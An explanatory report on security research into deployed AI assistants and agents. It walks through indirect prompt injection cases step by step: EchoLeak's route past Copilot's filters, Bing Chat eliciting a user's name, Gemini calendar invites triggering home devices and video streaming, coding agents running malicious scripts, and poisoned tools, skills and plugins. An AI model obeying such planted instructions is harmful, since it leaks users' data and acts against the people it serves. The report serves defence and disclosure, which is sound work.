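# Security research on deployed AI systems and the threats that integration creates

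## What changes for security when AI is built into a product or a workflow?

Security research on deployed AI systems looks for weaknesses in products that contain a language model, such as email assistants, customer-service software, coding tools and web browsers. A deployed AI system is the model plus the software, data, permissions and users around it in a real product or company. Researchers study the system as deployed to find out whether an outsider could make it give up private data, alter records or stop working. These are failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively. Fairness and bias are also important, but other specialists study them.

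The field grew because companies began building language models into their software. A chatbot in a browser tab answers the person typing, but company software now gives the same kind of model text from customers, suppliers and strangers, and acts on the output, often with an employee's access rights. Programmers have dealt with hostile text for decades, mostly by keeping it strictly separate from commands. Most of the security problems arise because a language model does not allow that separation.

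### From a model to a product

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a stopping rule ends the loop. In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk on a year of testing such systems at the chip maker NVIDIA, Harang (2024) pointed out that because the draw is random, an unlikely output will turn up sooner or later. An assistant that goes wrong once in a thousand enquiries and handles two hundred a day can be expected to fail about every five days.

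The other consequence is that instructions and data reach the model through the same input. Harang gives the example of a request to translate a sentence into German, where the sentence is an instruction to forget the translation and calculate a square root. The model may translate the sentence, calculate the square root, or do both, because nothing in the input reliably distinguishes instructions from data.

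A model on its own has no access to a company's files and no memory of earlier conversations, so developers build other software around it. In a simple chatbot, that software combines the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the new question into the context (all the text the model receives at one time). It then runs the model and shows the answer.

Retrieval adds the company's own documents to the model's context. In a common design, software first cuts the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, pastes them into the context and then runs the model to write an answer. The programmer fixes the order of these steps in advance.

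With an agent, the order of steps is no longer fixed. An agent is a language model run in a loop that can call tools, receive the results and choose its next step. A tool is a function such as searching mail or querying a database. To call a tool, the model outputs text that requests the call and gives the values to use. Ordinary code then makes the call with credentials the company has given it, so the model never accesses the database directly. The code adds the result to the context and the model runs again, until it outputs a final answer.

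### A sales assistant and the people who can write to it

Suppose a company has a contact form on its public website. An AI sales assistant reads each new enquiry, looks up the sender in the customer records and drafts a reply, which a salesperson reads and sends. This is an ordinary use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports from a Census Bureau survey that 52% of American firms that use AI use it in sales and marketing, more than in any other function.

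Several people can put words into this assistant's context, and the company knows some of them much better than others.

| Who writes | What reaches the context |
|---|---|
| The vendor of the assistant | Standing instructions and descriptions of the tools |
| The company's administrator | House rules, reply templates, price lists |
| The salesperson | The request for a draft, and any corrections |
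| Anyone with a web browser | The name, company and message typed into the form |
| Past correspondents and colleagues | Old emails and notes kept in the customer's record |

The assistant's context combines instructions from the vendor, the administrator and the salesperson, who have some authority to direct it, with text from people who have none, such as a stranger who filled in a form or a customer whose email from three years ago is still in a record. Harang's rule for such systems is that an attacker is "anyone who can get their content into an LLM prompt".

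A trust boundary is the line in a system where material from a less trusted source meets a more trusted part. The sales assistant has one where the form's text enters the context, next to the vendor's instructions. It has another where the model's output reaches the lookup tool, because a stranger may have shaped that output and the tool can open customer records. A third is at the edge of the company, where the reply goes out to whatever address the sender gave. Logs are easy to forget, but if the software keeps a copy of every context, anyone who can read the logs can also read pieces of the customer records.

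Before the assistant was added, a program stored the form's message as text without acting on it, and a salesperson read it. A stranger could lie to the salesperson but couldn't direct the database. Now the stranger's message is part of the input that determines which record the software fetches next. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's context to make it follow an attacker's instructions. It is called *indirect* prompt injection when the text arrives in material the system reads, as it would here, rather than in the user's own request.

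Older defences work poorly against attacks on language models. A program can defend against a classic database attack by rejecting or neutralising the few characters that have a special meaning to the database. Course notes from Loyola Marymount University explain that this fails with a language model because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways, including in another language or an encoding, so no list of forbidden phrases is complete. Harang advises treating the model's output as if an attacker had written it, and building each tool as though it faced the open internet. The salesperson can catch a strange or indiscreet reply by checking the draft, but that check comes too late to stop a lookup that ran before the draft existed.

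### The vocabulary of flaws

Most of the terms in this field are older than language models. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the system's owner did not mean to allow. An exploit is the input or program that uses the flaw. For example, if the assistant's lookup tool returns any customer's record on request, that is a vulnerability. A form message that gets the assistant to quote a competitor's record in its reply would be the exploit.

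A threat model sets out who might attack, what they can reach and what the owner wants to protect. For the sales assistant, it might describe a person with a web browser and no account who wants other customers' data. This person can fill in the form, receive replies and try again as often as they like. The model might leave out a dishonest administrator, who can read the records anyway. Least privilege is the rule that a program or person gets only the access the task requires. The lookup tool would follow this rule by returning one record per enquiry, with only the fields that a reply needs.

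Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's product usually follow coordinated disclosure, reporting it privately to the maker and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. Many published flaws get a CVE, a public identifier for a known software vulnerability, so anyone running the affected version can look it up.

Harang's talk includes two CVEs in old versions of LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models. In CVE-2023-36189, a component had the model translate a question into a database query and then ran that query. Anyone who could influence the question could therefore influence what the database did, within the component's permissions. In CVE-2023-32786, model output helped determine a web address that the server then fetched, so an attacker could make the server request internal network addresses that outsiders cannot reach. Harang recommends two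 old remedies. The programmer should write the query or address in advance and let the model supply only the values, and the component should have fewer permissions.

### The model, the product and the installation

People who talk about "AI security" often mean different objects, and findings about one do not carry over to the others.

Research on **the model alone** covers attacks such as slipping bad examples into its training data, recovering private training data from its answers, or copying the model through many queries. It also covers jailbreaks, which are inputs a user writes to get a model to produce what its developer forbids. Harang did not count jailbreaks as a security issue "unless you really squint hard". That view is defensible for the sales assistant, whose user is an employee with nothing to gain from making it swear. It is less defensible in general, and his own list of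 problems seen in practice includes users who got around a system's content rules and reached sensitive information.

**The product** is the model plus the retrieval, tools, display and settings that a vendor ships with it. One of Harang's cases shows why it needs its own study. An application answered questions about a table of data by having a model write Python code, which then ran in a restricted environment. A separate check kept users on topic. Testing the model alone would not have revealed a gap in the restriction that let code reach the operating system indirectly. The application also showed users its intermediate results, including those of the topic check. Harang's colleague Kai Greshake built a single input in layers, one to pass the topic check, others to steer the steps in between, and the innermost to break out of the restricted environment and run a command on the machine.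 The team immediately blocked the release. For the longer term, Harang recommended running such code in a sealed, short-lived environment with no outside network.

**The installation** is one company's copy of the product, with that company's data, accounts and working habits. Harang describes assistants that search all of a company's documents. People are bad at setting file permissions, but for years this mattered little because nobody came across the badly protected files. A good search tool finds them at once. An employee may then read a file that was never meant for them, even though the model and the product both work as designed. The vendor cannot patch this, and it will not get a CVE, because CVEs are usually assigned to flaws in products.

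*FAFO*, an undated post by Lucas, a member of NVIDIA's AI red team (a group that attacks its own side's systems to test them), makes the general case for studying systems over models. A system's other components can reduce or magnify a model's risk in ways that measurements of the model do not predict, and companies replace models like any other part. Lucas and Harang worked on the same team, so they draw on the same body of experience. The model still matters, because one that follows planted instructions less often gives every product built on it a better starting point. Lucas also accepts that developers need to understand a model's shortcomings before they can engineer around them.

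### Who does this research

Product security teams such as NVIDIA's work inside the company that makes the system. They can read the source code and stop a release, though their employer decides how much to make public. Independent researchers have the same access as any customer. Harang credits one of them, Johann Rehberger, with first publicising a technique in which an assistant displays a link or image whose web address carries private data to an attacker's server.

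University groups tend to build controlled versions of an attack and measure them. The "Phantom" attack of 2024, which Harang takes from Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, plants a document that a retrieval system will pick up when a question touches on a chosen subject. Security firms also publish many findings. Because they sell protection against the problems they describe, their figures need more caution than their demonstrations, which others can often repeat. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models and agents too, sometimes before release.

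### How far integration has gone

Estimates of business use of AI vary widely depending on who answers and what the question is. The US Census Bureau surveys employers every two weeks. At the end of July 2026, 22% of US businesses used AI, four percentage points more than at the start of the year, according to Bureau data cited in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026), an article for the Minneapolis Fed. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, the share ranged from 17% to 20%, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

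Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones, because the Bureau then stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Around 117,000 businesses answered in the winter when the Bureau added extra AI questions, but Bonney and colleagues put the response rate at only about 10%. The series also gives a two-person shop the same weight as a bank. When firms are weighted by employment, Bonney and colleagues' 18% for that winter becomes 32%.

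Other methods give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) shows more than half of businesses paying for an AI product by September 2026. Its data seem to come from customers of the payments company Ramp, who would not be a random sample.

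A system that fetches outside text on its own and acts on it gives strangers a much larger opening than an employee who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot, so figures on agents are a better guide to security exposure than counts of AI users. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. At organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. "Scaling" is the respondents' own description, and McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI. The shares are lower within any single function. IDM's summary, *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, gives 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management and 3% for manufacturing.

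In the same survey, about 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build the software itself with coding agents. Software that a company writes for its own use has no outside vendor to issue fixes, and independent researchers will rarely get to see it.

Large companies that build AI into their products or workflows commonly connect it to outside data sources. IANS Research's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports that 74% of enterprise AI environments pull in data from external sources through programming interfaces, plug-ins or MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools and data to agents through a common standard. IANS sells security advice, and the figure comes from its own data.

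Many small firms use AI that comes built into their software. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses, a group keener on AI than most. Of those who use AI, 54% use features inside software such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and 18% use agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). About 74% have no formal policy on how employees may use AI, according to the same newspaper's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

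In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations said they assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 804 respondents included many cybersecurity leaders, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, so the share across all companies is probably lower. An "assessment" could also be anything from a vendor questionnaire to a serious attempt to break in. About a third of the organisations had no process, and another 24% assess a tool only once, which is of little use once the vendor has replaced the model inside it.

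## How can an email or a document take control of an AI assistant?

Indirect prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data in the same input. In a typical assistant, developers use special markers to separate their instructions from the user's request, and they may add a line of text saying that an email follows. They also train models to give some parts of the input priority over others. But the labels are tokens like the rest, and they can only shift the probabilities of the tokens that come next. Nothing in the model guarantees that a sentence in an email won't affect which tool the model calls.

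Training a model to ignore every instruction in retrieved text would not solve this, because users often want the assistant to follow those instructions, as when they ask it to deal with a client's email or set up a program according to its manual. The right response depends on who wrote the text and what the user intended, and the model has to infer much of this from the text itself. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, concludes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably rank instructions by their origin.

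### Why the database fix does not carry over

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is a language in which programs send queries to a database. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's name into a line of SQL, a visitor can type a "name" containing punctuation that ends the name early, followed by a command, which the database will run. The reliable fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the query with a placeholder where the name belongs and supplies the name separately. The database takes the structure of the query from the first part alone, so it can only use the name as a value to look up, whatever characters the visitor typed.

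The pre-written query that Harang recommended for LangChain works the same way. It protects the database from the model's output, but the model's input has no equivalent protection.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads people. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, identified only as David C, wrote that many web security specialists thought the two problems were alike, which could lead them to rely on the wrong defences. A database engine handles commands and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference, but a language model only predicts the next token. If a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve it, the model has no built-in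 way to treat that line as data rather than a command.

Developers can still make the attack harder by marking the data, training the model to favour the real instructions, or trying to detect injections. David C supports such measures but says they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself lacks. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they should assume that some attacks on a language model will succeed, and ask how much damage an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. If the company could not tolerate that damage, the task may not suit a language model.

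His claim is about current models, and he says only that there is a "good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. A model could still become very good at ignoring planted instructions. But a low failure rate protects less than it appears to, because attackers choose the wording and can try again. A filter that stops 95% of attempts lets through one malicious email in twenty, and emails cost almost nothing to send. Willison calls 95% a failing grade in web security. Repeated attempts also help defenders, because failed tool calls in the logs can reveal an attacker who is still refining the wording.

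David C does accept the historical comparison with SQL injection. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but websites adopted databases faster than they adopted the fix, and attacks peaked around 2010. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without accounting for prompt injection in the design.

### The first demonstrations

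Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In the indirect form, the attacker never interacts with the system directly, and the user is the victim. The researchers argued that once an application retrieves outside text, processing that text resembles running a stranger's code. An attacker could put instructions on a web page and wait for a search to find it, email them to someone whose assistant reads the mail, or get a user to copy and paste them.

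The main real product they tested was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. In Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat could open in a sidebar and read the page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in a part of a page that browsers do not display. They kept the page on their own computer so the public would not come across it.

In one test, the hidden text told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher played the user and asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and their job. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" website, with the name spelled backwards in the address. Clicking the link would have sent the name to whoever ran the site. The hidden text had not supplied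 the small talk or the offer of an exclusive website.

Microsoft's Bing Chat already ended the session if a user typed a jailbreak, but it accepted the same kind of text from a web page. In most of the tests, the planted instructions also stayed in effect for the rest of the conversation.

Greshake and colleagues built mock applications on OpenAI's models, with simulated email, web access and memory, to test attacks that needed more tools. One planted email made the assistant read the user's address book and forward the email to the contacts, whose own assistants could then do the same. Another attack made the assistant fetch new instructions from the attacker's server before each answer. A third made the assistant save part of the attack to its long-term memory. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation and it read the instructions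 again.

The attack was weakest on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Instructions in the comments of a software package could influence Copilot's suggestions in small examples, but the effect was much weaker in larger programs. An attacker could not easily predict which pieces of code Copilot would put in its context.

Greshake and colleagues showed that the attacks were possible but did not report success rates, so their results leave open how often the attacks would work on a stranger's machine with real mail in the inbox. Their mock email assistant could also do things that few products could in early 2023, but two years later Microsoft was selling an assistant that searched its users' real mailboxes.

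### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Outsiders who cannot use Copilot can still email someone who does. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that one such email could make Copilot leak company data, an attack they called EchoLeak. Aim Labs belonged to Aim Security, which sold protective filters for AI systems and is now part of Cato Networks. Ravia (2025), the head of the team, gives the fullest account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), relies on Aim's account for the technical steps and adds a threat model.

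Companies usually filter incoming mail for spam and malicious attachments. This email was plain text that resembled normal business correspondence, so Reddy and Gujral assume it would reach the inbox. The sender needed no account with the company and no earlier contact with the victim.

**Copilot retrieves the email.** The email does nothing until an employee asks a question that brings it into Copilot's context. An email about one subject would match few questions, so Aim's researchers wrote a long one with sections on everyday staff matters, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated their instructions in every section. If Copilot searches passage by passage, a question on any of those matters may retrieve a section with the instructions. Only employees could ask Copilot questions, but its answers could draw on text written by outsiders. Aim did not know how Copilot's search worked internally,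 but reported that the method worked for various topics, without giving a success rate.

**The injection filter misses the email.** Microsoft used a classifier, a program trained on examples, to recognise prompt injections and keep them from the model. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI or Copilot, so the email looked like a request from one colleague to another, as much office email does. Ravia also blames the lack of realistic attacks for training such classifiers.

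**Copilot's filter missed one kind of link.** The attacker instructed the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address on the attacker's server. A server can log every address that visitors request, so requesting this one would give the attacker the data. Microsoft had anticipated this and used a filter to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. But the filter recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format text. Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line, and the filter didn't remove links written that way. At this point the attack worked only if the employee clicked the link.

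A browser automatically fetches the images in an answer when it displays the answer. The researchers had the model produce an image in place of the link, using the same alternative notation, and the filter missed that too. But the browser blocked the image because Copilot's web page had a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser can load images, and the attacker's server was not on the list.

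**An approved domain carries the data out.** The list included several of Microsoft's own domains, so the researchers searched these for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for internal websites, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a service in Teams that didn't require this step. The image's address pointed to Teams and included the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data. The policy allowed the browser to contact Teams, and it could not stop Microsoft's server from then contacting the attacker's server because it restricted only the browser's connections.

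Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have alerted the employee, so the email also asked its "recipient" not to mention the email. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would see only something like a broken image.

EchoLeak fits the usual meaning of zero-click because the employee only had to use Copilot as intended. Some of Aim's other claims go too far. The attack copied data but altered none, so it was not the complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity" that Ravia calls it. It could reach only what was in the context, such as the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had retrieved. That could still include confidential material, and the attacker did not need to know the names of the company's files because the model picked out what looked sensitive.

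Microsoft had begun work on a remedy by April and fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had dealt with the problem before any customer was affected. Its advisory also reported no exploitation, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim knew of no victims either. Customers still have to rely mainly on Microsoft for this assurance, because an attack that hides its source and shows the user almost nothing leaves them little to check.

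### Willison's three conditions for data theft

EchoLeak needed several clever steps, but a simple combination of three properties made it worth attempting. A few days after the disclosure, Willison wrote that an attacker can steal data through an AI system that has access to private data, takes in content the attacker can influence, and can send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

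The sales assistant from earlier meets all three, although the company would find some easier to give up than others.

| Condition | How the sales assistant meets it | What the company loses by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The lookup tool opens customer records | Drafts that take account of past orders and agreed prices |
| Untrusted content | Strangers write the form messages, and old emails sit in the records | The ability to read enquiries, which is the assistant's purpose |
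| A way out | The reply leaves the company, and the drafting window may load images or links | Formatted drafts, and any chance of sending replies without a check |

Restricting the lookup tool to the sender's own record would offer limited protection, because the assistant identifies the sender only from the form. A stranger can type a customer's name there and give a different address for the reply. The company would have to confirm that the address belongs to the customer before the software opened the record.

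The least burdensome defense is to block the routes by which data can leave. The salesperson already checks each draft, which guards against leaks in the reply itself. But if the drafting window loads images, as Copilot's did, it could send another customer's prices to a stranger's server before the salesperson starts reading. The company would need to show drafts as plain text and check for links that could contain hidden data.

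Willison lists fourteen products or features with this weakness between April 2023 and February 2025, from ChatGPT and Google Bard to Slack and Amazon Q. He reports that almost all the vendors fixed the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which data leaked. This protects customers quickly, but the model still follows planted instructions, and EchoLeak shows how easily a vendor can overlook a route.

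Customers can also create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different sources, and then no single vendor can fix it. Sometimes one connection is enough, as with GitHub's official MCP server, which could read both private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and could publish changes that exposed the private code.

A company can use the three conditions to identify where data theft is possible, but not to estimate how likely it is. Systems that meet the conditions vary in how hard they are to attack. Some are easy to trick, as Willison suggests when he writes that an attacker can "easily" trick a system that meets them, but Aim's researchers had to defeat four defences to steal data from Copilot without a click. The conditions also cover only theft. An assistant that cannot send data out could still delete a record or quote a false price.

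Willison worries that developers dismiss prompt injection because they confuse it with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user tricks the chatbot, and a company may not much care if the result is an embarrassing answer. Some specialists confuse the two as well. Reddy and Gujral define indirect prompt injection and then immediately give as an example a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak, in which the user was the attacker.

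### The same pattern in 2026

After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, researchers still found the same combination in major products. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports an attack on Google's Gemini assistant that the security company Miggo Security described in January 2026. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company calendars. A filter on links and images would not have stopped the attack, because the data left through a normal calendar function. Google has since fixed the flaw.

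A case from August 2026 is closer to EchoLeak. Atlassian makes Jira, where teams track their work as tickets, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. Its assistant, Rovo, searches both and can also draw on connected products from other companies. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a report by PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, describes a user who uploads a document containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as requested. It then adds what it finds to the end of an attacker's web address and opens that address with a tool for retrieving web pages, so the text of the tickets and documents appears in the attacker's server log. A user who returns to the chat later sees only the suggested ticket changes.

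EchoLeak needed a browser to load an image, but Atlassian's Rovo made the request itself. PromptArmor found no check on whether Rovo had composed the address it was opening. In PromptArmor's test, the attack still worked when web search was turned off for the whole organisation. Many would expect that setting, which administrators control, to prevent such requests, but it did not remove the tool that opens pages. Nobody appears to have confirmed this independently.

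PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, but The Hacker News (2026) disagrees because the victim has to give Rovo the poisoned file. PromptArmor's published demonstration does depend on that upload, though uploading a document found online is fairly normal use, and PromptArmor says the instructions could also arrive in a support ticket. Either way, the user never approves the step that sends the data out. The attack can reach only the data that user is allowed to see, which could still be a lot if the user has wide access.

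PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It wrote again in June and July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August with the flaw still open. The Hacker News could not establish whether Atlassian had fixed it by 8 August. The flaw had no CVE, and PromptArmor's report contained no evidence of real attacks. Rovo is on by default on Atlassian's paid Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans.

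Another security company, Varonis, independently found a different attack on Rovo. A link opened Rovo with the attacker's instructions entered as the user's own request, so this was prompt injection, but not the indirect kind. One click by a signed-in employee was enough, and the tester used it to extract a private access key from Confluence. Atlassian fixed that flaw on 8 July and paid a $6,000 reward. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that Rovo's own browsing agent sent the data out. Neither Varonis nor PromptArmor has said whether the July fix affects the attack through uploaded files.

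Willison had earlier examined an attack on Atlassian's MCP server. The server could read issues filed by the public, access private data and post replies that the public could see. He doubted that Atlassian could fully fix a product that combined these abilities, and recommended that a person approve any reply an attacker might be able to read.

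## What can an attacker do once the assistant can act?

If the company lets its sales assistant send replies, update customer records and book meetings on its own, a stranger who hijacks it through the contact form can do those things as well as obtain data. The prompt injection works the same way as when the assistant only wrote drafts.

| What the attacker gains | What the system must have | With the sales assistant |
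|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Tools that change something | It cancels a customer's meeting |
| Code execution | A tool that runs commands | Rare in sales, normal in coding agents |
| Stolen credentials | Passwords or keys within the agent's reach | It reveals the key to the customer database |
| Lasting presence | Memory, or records that return to the context | A planted note steers every later reply to that customer |
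| Spread | A route to other users or agents | Its reply carries the instructions to the customer's own assistant |
| Corrupted advice or records | A person or program that relies on the output | It quotes a false price |

One gain often leads to another. For example, an attacker who can run code on a machine can usually read the credentials stored there.

### Unauthorised actions through a calendar invitation

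Google's Gemini assistants can read a user's calendar and email, control appliances through Google Home and open apps on an Android phone. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested what an outsider could do with these abilities. They assumed an attacker who knows the victim's Gmail address and can send an invitation, an email or a shared document, but has no special equipment and no expertise in attacking models. In most of the tests, the attacker put instructions for Gemini in the title of a calendar invitation, and the attack began when the user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings.

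Google had built some protection into Gemini. A central model plans the work and hands tasks to separate agents for the calendar, the home and so on. Only the central model can start an agent, so a hijacked calendar agent cannot turn on the boiler itself. But the calendar agent has to pass meeting titles back to the central model, and the planted title was among them. It contained an instruction to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then use the home agent. When the user thanked Gemini, the central model followed the instruction.

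With this delay, the researchers opened a window, turned on a boiler and switched on lights, using only their own accounts and homes. On Android, they made Gemini open web addresses. One revealed the phone's approximate location and started a download, another sent out the titles of six meetings, and a third opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. They also leaked the subject line of an email. In simpler tests, Gemini deleted a calendar event, read abuse aloud and recommended a crowdfunding project. The paper counts fourteen scenarios, but it relies on an earlier demonstration by Rehberger for memory poisoning, and it argues that a self-spreading email would work but doesn't demonstrate one.

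To rate the risks, Nassi and colleagues adapted a standard for cybersecurity in cars. The impact of an attack is its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, covering equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the user has to do. By the paper's description, most of the attacks score 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 respectively, which averages 2.5. An average of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely".

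The researchers rated four risks critical: video streaming, opening the windows, email theft and the worm. They rated two others very high and four high. These ten make up 71% of the fourteen risks, although the paper gives 73%. None of the six scores measures how often Gemini followed the planted instructions, so "very likely" means that the attack is easy to attempt.

The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google says it tested these defences against the original attacks and many variations. It also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a similar set of defences would leave no risk above medium. They assumed,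 but did not test, that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) doubted that such fixes could solve the problem, writing of these attacks in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* that there was "no way to block them as a class". In Miggo's calendar attack of January 2026, described earlier, creating an event was both the unauthorised action and the means of stealing data, and the user saw only a harmless answer. The Hacker News quotes another security firm, Praetorian, as saying more generally that any field, log or file an assistant can write to may become a means of extracting data.

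### Code execution on a developer's machine

Coding agents run commands to test and repair software, and these commands can generally do whatever the developer's account can. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute showed how an attacker could exploit this in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The victim was having the agent check an open-source library for flaws, a practice security specialists recommend.

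According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the library's documentation presented a script as a normal part of its security checks. The script appeared to run familiar tools, but it also started a malicious program. A decoy source file made that program look like a legitimate part of the library. The agent was in a mode that lets it run commands it judges safe without asking for approval. It judged the script safe and ran it.

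The attack worked with recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It requires a developer to choose the hostile library and use the automatic mode. A developer who approved each command by hand could stop the script, but only if they understood what it did.

A flaw in the coding tool Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, shows how an attack can succeed even when a developer has to approve commands. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found that planted instructions could silently change settings that other programs read when they start. The developer might then approve a harmless command, such as listing the versions of a project, and the altered settings would make that command run the attacker's code.

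Once the attacker's code is running, the attacker no longer needs the model, and the intrusion becomes an ordinary one. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 attacks and studies, including two in which Rehberger used prompt injection against Anthropic's computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin to install conventional remote-control software.

### How tools, skills and project files carry instructions

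Besides hostile libraries, attackers can reach a coding agent through text in the tools and packages that developers connect to it. An MCP server gives a connected agent a name and description for each tool, and the agent's software puts these in the model's context so that it can choose which tool to use. In tool poisoning, the attacker adds instructions to a tool's description. These instructions can influence the model before it calls the tool, and they can also be about other tools. The security consultancy Trail of Bits demonstrated in 2025 that a malicious MCP server could steal a user's conversation history.

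Skills are harder to police because their purpose is to give the agent instructions. Filtering out every instruction would make a skill useless, so the user has to decide whether to trust its author. In January 2026, PromptArmor used a malicious skill file to make Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, send out a user's files. Project instruction files raise the same problem. When they open a project, many coding agents read such a file to learn how to build and test the software, so anyone who can change the file can change what the agent does.

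Plugins can add both instructions and programs. The Hacker News reports on a malicious Claude Code plugin that used hooks, commands that run automatically at certain points, to avoid human approval and steal files. Careful developers often "pin" a plugin to an exact version they have checked. But Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reports a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that let a plugin's owner replace a pinned version with malicious code.

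Where malicious text appears can matter as much as its wording. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents identical malicious text in a static file, in a log and in an error message returned by another team's service. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the attacker's action in 8.9% of trials with the file, 35.6% with the log and 93.3% with the error message. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. An agent repairing a failure has good reason to act on error messages, and it cannot do its job if it ignores them.

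These were controlled tests on a small application, in which the attacker had already taken over the other team's service. Commercial coding agents resisted more often, but the attacks still succeeded in 61.3% of trials with Codex and 58.7% with Claude Code. The paper calls this "direct" injection because the attacker's service sends the text while the agent is working, but by the usual definition it is indirect, since the text does not come from the user.

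### Stolen credentials and "Comment and Control"

GitHub hosts software projects and runs automated jobs for them through GitHub Actions. A workflow is a file in the project that lists which programs to run when something happens, such as a stranger opening an issue (a bug report or request). Many projects now use workflows to start an AI agent that sorts issues or reviews proposed code. The agent needs a key for its model and often a token that lets it write to the project. The owner stores these as secrets, which outsiders cannot read, and GitHub supplies them when the job runs. The agent therefore has access to the key and any token while it reads text from strangers.

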